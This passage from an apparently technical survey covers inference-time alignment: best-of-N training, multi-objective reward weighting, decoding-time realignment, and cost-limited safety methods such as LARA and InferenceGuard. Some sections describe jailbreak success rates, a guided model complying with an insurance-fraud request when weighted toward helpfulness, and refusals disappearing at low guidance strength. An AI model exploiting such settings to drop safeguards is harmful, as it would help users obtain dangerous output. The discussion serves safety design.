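In the earlier single-pixel example, guidance moved the mean from 0.50 to 0.54 with a variance of 0.01. The untrained model starts with a divergence of 0.08 from the guided teacher and learns to predict 0.54 directly, without a reward model or its gradient. It also learns the teacher's mistakes, including any that come from misleading guesses at the finished image. In the previous section's comparison, HyperAlign was about 32 times as fast as the steering method DyMO. This gives an idea of the time that could be saved, although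 HyperAlign trains an extra network on rewards instead of copying a sampler.

### Training a model for the selection that follows

The goal of distillation is a model that no longer needs search. If the developer plans to keep searching, a different model may be best, because search needs variety in the model's outputs.

The training losses that Ousherovitch and Tewari derive for this purpose work by reweighting the examples. Suppose a question counts as solved if any of N attempts is correct. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt is correct, their method multiplies the usual supervised update by

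$$\frac{N p (1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

With N = 64, the multiplier is 0.72 for a question the model answers correctly 1% of the time and 0.008 for one it answers correctly 10% of the time. Training therefore concentrates on the harder question, because 64 attempts at the easier one almost always include a correct answer.

Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on competition mathematics problems. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training with this loss raised the share of problems solved in 64 attempts from 59.8% to 67.6%. The share solved in one attempt fell from 15.8% to 13.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. The 64-attempt figure counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which assumes a perfect checker. They also derive a version for best-of-N with a reward, but tested it only on generating proteins.

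Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on preferences in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*. They describe an earlier framework, InfAlign, whose algorithm transforms the reward so that ordinary reinforcement learning prepares a model for best-of-N. That algorithm is limited to selection rules of that type, a single reward, and maximising the win rate against a reference model. Their method, non-linear GRPO, is meant to remove all three limits.

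One of the paper's examples shows why the selection step matters. Answers lie on a scale from 0 to 1. Some users value an answer $y$ at $1-y^2$, so they prefer 0, and others value it at $1-(1-y)^2$, so they prefer 1. A model that gives only one answer does best by choosing 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to everyone, while a model that picks 0 or 1 at random is worth only 0.5 on average. If each user instead gets the best of four draws according to their own reward, the model that always answers 0.5 is still worth 0.75, but the random model is worth 0.94, because all four draws miss the user's preferred answer only one time in 16.

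Non-linear GRPO replaces each answer's reward with an estimate of how much making that answer slightly more likely would improve the result after selection, and leaves the rest of the training algorithm unchanged. Takakura and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used larger reward models to judge the results. It achieved better combinations of the two scores than standard training with best-of-4, but did no better with a single answer per prompt.

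A developer therefore has to know how people will use the model. Training it for 64 attempts per prompt can make a single answer slightly worse, and users of an open model may never sample more than one.

### Rivals or stages of one process?

The break-even formula helps to choose between training and search for a single decision about where to spend computation, but over the life of a model the two work better as stages. Ousherovitch and Tewari describe a cycle in which search finds good answers, learning stores them in the weights, and the improved model makes the next search more effective. Even the DPO model in Li and colleagues' comparison fits this description, because its training pairs were the best and worst of five sampled answers.

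A developer could first test a new reward model with best-of-N, which leaves no training run to undo if the answers get worse. Once the reward model has proved reliable and the number of queries is well past the break-even point, distillation can provide the common improvements with little compute per query. Search is then worth the extra compute mainly on difficult or important prompts, where general habits learned in training are not enough.

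Developers have used reward-based selection in this way for released models. Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that J-BOND was used to train Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1. According to Sun and colleagues, fine-tuning on answers selected by best-of-N played a key role in aligning Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. In both cases the selection took place during training, and the released models can answer in a single pass. These accounts don't show whether companies also choose among several answers before replying to users of their closed products.

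## Changing preferences and adding safety limits without retraining

Training preferences into the weights reduces the compute needed for each answer, but it also gives everyone the same preferences. An inference-time method can use a different reward for each user, task or prompt. Pan and colleagues count this ability to switch objectives without retraining among the main advantages of leaving the weights unchanged. *EXACT* (2026), a method that learns a user's preferences from pairs of answers, also allows one person's preferences to vary by topic. For example, a user may want one-line answers about cooking and long ones about tax.

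### Weighted rewards

Suppose one reward model scores helpfulness, $r_1$, and another scores harmlessness, $r_2$. The simplest way to combine them is $r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, where the weights add up to 1. Here are three possible answers to a question about combining two medicines:

| Answer | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Total at $w_1 = 0.8$ | At 0.5 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed advice | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
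| General advice with a warning | 6 | 7 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Refusal | 1 | 10 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

Best-of-N would return a different answer in each of the last three columns, even though the candidates and reward models are the same. Equal weights don't necessarily give the rewards equal importance, because the scale of a reward model is arbitrary. With equal weights, doubling every helpfulness score would make the detailed advice win by 10 to 9.5.

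### Changing β after training

RLHF and DPO fix β during training, and finding a good value usually takes several runs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, showed how to vary it afterwards. As in preference-guided diffusion, the method raises the effect of training to a power, here called the strength $s$:

$$\pi^*_{\beta/s}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right)^{s}$$

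In the three-answer example from earlier sections, the target at β = 1 makes A 0.57 times, B 1.55 times and C 4.22 times as likely as before. Squaring these factors, multiplying them by the original probabilities and rescaling gives 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52, the target at β = 0.5.

Rescaling over all possible texts is impractical, so the method, DeRa, works token by token. It mixes the two models' logits (the scores each model converts into token probabilities) as $s \cdot h_{\text{tuned}} + (1-s) \cdot h_{\text{ref}}$. This only approximates the exact target. In the example, with $s = 2$, DeRa would open with "Yes" 84% of the time instead of 87%.

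The approximation worked well for summarising Reddit posts. Liu and colleagues trained a model at β = 0.1, tried strengths from 0.5 to 10, and compared the results with models retrained at the matching values of β. The results generally agreed, even above $s = 1$, and both methods indicated that the original β was too high. Large strengths can still make the output worse. When the task was to rewrite arguments about student debt without adding anything, the model invented claims at a very low strength, stayed faithful at 2, and at 5 copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

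DeRa doubles the time and memory for each answer because both models have to run. Liu and colleagues therefore also suggest using it to find a promising β and then retraining only at that value.

### Letting users choose the trade-off

GenARM can combine several objectives, but it needs a separate reward model for each and runs all of them on every token. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with one reward model that takes the user's weights for the objectives as an input. Each training step draws weights at random, say 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, and minimises the weighted sum of the two preference losses. One training run therefore covers the whole range of trade-offs, and GenARM's decoding rule still applies.

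*UniARM* refines the design by sharing one set of internal features across all objectives, which the user's weights scale and shift. The table shows its tests on Alpaca-7B with 11 settings of the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness. "Range" is the hypervolume, the area of score combinations that a method's results match or beat. "Fit" is the weighted reward, averaged over the settings. Rewarded Soups and MOD both train one model per objective, then Rewarded Soups mixes the models' parameters and MOD mixes their logits.

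| Method | Trains the answering model? | Range | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | Yes | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | Yes | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | No | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | No | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | No | 129.2 | 3.58 |

Adjustable guidance did better here than mixing trained models. However, the same reward models seem to have labelled UniARM's training pairs and scored the results, which gives UniARM an advantage. Baseline results also vary a lot between papers. In Lin and colleagues' own test on the same dataset, GenARM's fit was only 0.80. The gain in speed is clearer. With three objectives, PARM and UniARM each took 8.7 seconds to generate 128 tokens, while GenARM took 18.6.

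A model with fixed weights can still allow some such choices. Lin and colleagues describe methods that fine-tune a single model to follow the objective weights a user gives in the prompt. But adding an objective that wasn't part of the training requires another round of training, whereas a guided system needs only a new reward model.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, object that adding rewards together ignores conflicts between them. They model each objective as a party in a game that offers the language model a payment for each possible token. The payment can't exceed the objective's reward times its weight, and each party balances what it gains against what it pays. They prove that the game leads to a unique distribution over tokens. By their theorem, though, this distribution still maximises the weighted sum of rewards,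 with a stronger pull towards the reference model and an extra penalty for making any candidate much rarer. The game seems to affect how far answers move from the reference model more than how conflicts between objectives are resolved.

### Weights and limits

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help with insurance fraud. The guided model refused when all the weight was on harmlessness, recommended accurate claims and legal advice when the weights were equal, and complied when all the weight was on helpfulness. A weight can't rule out an answer, because enough helpfulness makes up for any amount of harm. In the medicine example with equal weights, the detailed advice would win if its helpfulness score rose above 11. Requiring a harmlessness score of at least 5 would rule it out regardless of its helpfulness.

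Limits can also select a compromise that no choice of weights would. Suppose the general advice scored 4 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness. Under any weights, either the detailed advice or the refusal would have a higher weighted score. A harmlessness limit of 5 would rule out the detailed advice, and the general advice would then beat the refusal on helpfulness.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) uses limits in this way, maximising one main objective while requiring the others only to be good enough. Ghosal reports in *Steering Generative AI on the Fly* that this method, SITAlign, outperformed other ways of combining objectives during decoding by up to 22.3%.

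### A limit on average harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, add a limit to the RLHF objective. A cost model scores the harm in each answer, $c(x,y)$, and the average cost must not exceed a budget τ:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

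The solution is the usual target distribution with the reward $r$ replaced by $r - \lambda c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm is penalised, and it is zero if the answers would meet the limit without a penalty. Suppose answer C in the three-answer example is harmful and has a cost of 1, while the other two answers have a cost of 0. At $\beta = 1$, the target returns C 21% of the time, so the average cost is 0.21. Lowering the average cost to 0.10 requires $\lambda = 0.88$, which reduces C's score from 2 to 1.12.

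C still comes up 10% of the time, because the limit applies to the average, not to each answer. The researchers acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures.

Their method, LARA, finds λ before anyone uses the system. Raising λ never increases the average cost, so a binary search over sample answers is enough. The researchers used 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and chose λ from the high end of its estimated range, as a safety margin. Best-of-20 then returned the answer with the highest $r - \lambda c$. Best-of-N only approximates the target distribution, so tests have to show whether it respects the limit. These are results for Llama-3.2-3B:

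| Limit on average cost | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | out of reach |

The limit held wherever the model's answers made that possible, but the trade-off grew steeply worse as the limit approached what those answers allowed. It is less clear what the limit means. Chittepu and colleagues chose −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen because Llama's average cost was already low, not because they judged those levels of harm acceptable. They also trained the cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss, so a cost of −4 has no absolute meaning, and the training doesn't ensure that it represents the same harm on two different prompts.

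Separate reward and cost models scored responses to 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other inference-time method tested. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO with a safety objective, and similarly harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the weights under the same kind of limit, did better still.

Safe RLHF also ranked first when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, but best-of-20's ratings hardly changed whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that the judge doesn't separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the ratings could also have barely changed because the cost model reacts to differences most readers would barely notice.

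### A limit on every answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a limit for each answer and claim to meet it with a probability approaching one. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a cost budget and searches block by block:

1. Sample several continuations of the text so far.
2. Subtract each continuation's cost from the remaining budget.
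3. Give a very large penalty to any continuation that uses up the budget, or that a small trained network predicts will lead to an answer that does.
4. Keep the continuations expected to be most helpful, and repeat.

If an answer has spent 6 of its 10 points, a continuation that costs 5 is out, however helpful it is.

The proof makes the penalty infinite. A system that overspent with any positive probability would then have an infinite average penalty, so one with a finite average overspends with probability zero. This reasoning depends on several assumptions:

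- The cost model's scores define safety. A harmful answer that the cost model scores as free counts as safe.
- Costs are never negative, so later text can't win back budget.
- The cost model can score unfinished answers.
- Some way of answering stays within the budget.
- The system follows the best possible policy.

The real algorithm doesn't meet the last condition, since it tries a limited number of continuations and may rely on a trained network's predictions. In tests with a budget of 10, 91.04% of answers from Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, stayed within the budget, as did 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which had. These percentages come from a cost model, not from people's judgements of whether the answers were safe. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, to future work.

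### Protection in the weights or outside them

The main argument for external safeguards is that they can be changed faster than a model can be retrained. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) points out that safety training is expensive to repeat and may not keep up with new jailbreaks. Ghosal likewise argues that a trained model can't adapt to attacks missing from its training, and reports that an inference-time defence called Immune cut the success rate of attacks by 30–60% across five models that accept images. An external limit is also easier to inspect, because a developer can read its value, log every answer it blocks and test it separately from the model. However, the cost model behind the limit is still a neural network, so the log doesn't show why it rejected an answer.

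An external safeguard protects only where someone runs it. If a company publishes a model's weights, people who download them get the model without the safeguard. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can run the safeguard on every query, but this adds computation each time. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), another inference-time safety method, takes 4.6 to 6.6 times as long as ordinary generation at its default setting. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 16.9 seconds per answer instead of 3.3. A lighter setting takes about twice as long as ordinary generation and keeps roughly 80% of the safety.

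Safety training adds no time to each answer, and every copy of the model's weights includes it. It also had the better results in Chittepu and colleagues' comparison. But its protection can be uneven. In Lin and Zhang's tests, the preference-trained Llama model still complied with about half of the attacks. Developers can train against each weakness once they know about it, though that takes another training run and checks that nothing else has got worse, while an external rule might take an afternoon to change.

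The evidence favours combining safety training with an inference-time limit where the developer controls the servers. InferenceGuard got its perfect score on the model that already had safety training, and without that training about one answer in eleven exceeded the safety limit. When the weights are published, only the training is sure to reach every user, although later fine-tuning can weaken it.

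### Who sets the preferences?

None of these methods determines who should choose the weights and limits. One reasonable division is for users to set the weights and developers to set the limits, with the limits applied first. In the medicine example, a user who chooses $w_1 = 0.8$ would get the detailed advice, unless the developer requires a harmlessness score of at least 5, in which case they would get the general advice. A user who chooses equal weights gets the general advice either way. If no candidate meets the limits, the developer needs a fallback, such as a refusal or a referral to a person.

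The division fails when one setting controls both style and safety. In Liu and colleagues' examples, lowering DeRa's strength changed the model's tone and also made it less likely to refuse a dangerous request. A developer who offers users this setting needs to set a minimum strength or add a separate safety limit, so that choosing a more casual tone doesn't also remove refusals.

Businesses and public bodies that build on a developer's model may want to set their own limits. Pan and colleagues describe CoSA, which gives the model a safety configuration with each request so that it can follow the norms of different cultures and regions. A school could use a stricter configuration than the developer's without much risk, but it is less clear who has the authority to approve a looser one. If any user can supply the configuration, it is only a preference and not a safety limit, so the developer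 has to check who is sending it and decide which limits no configuration can change.
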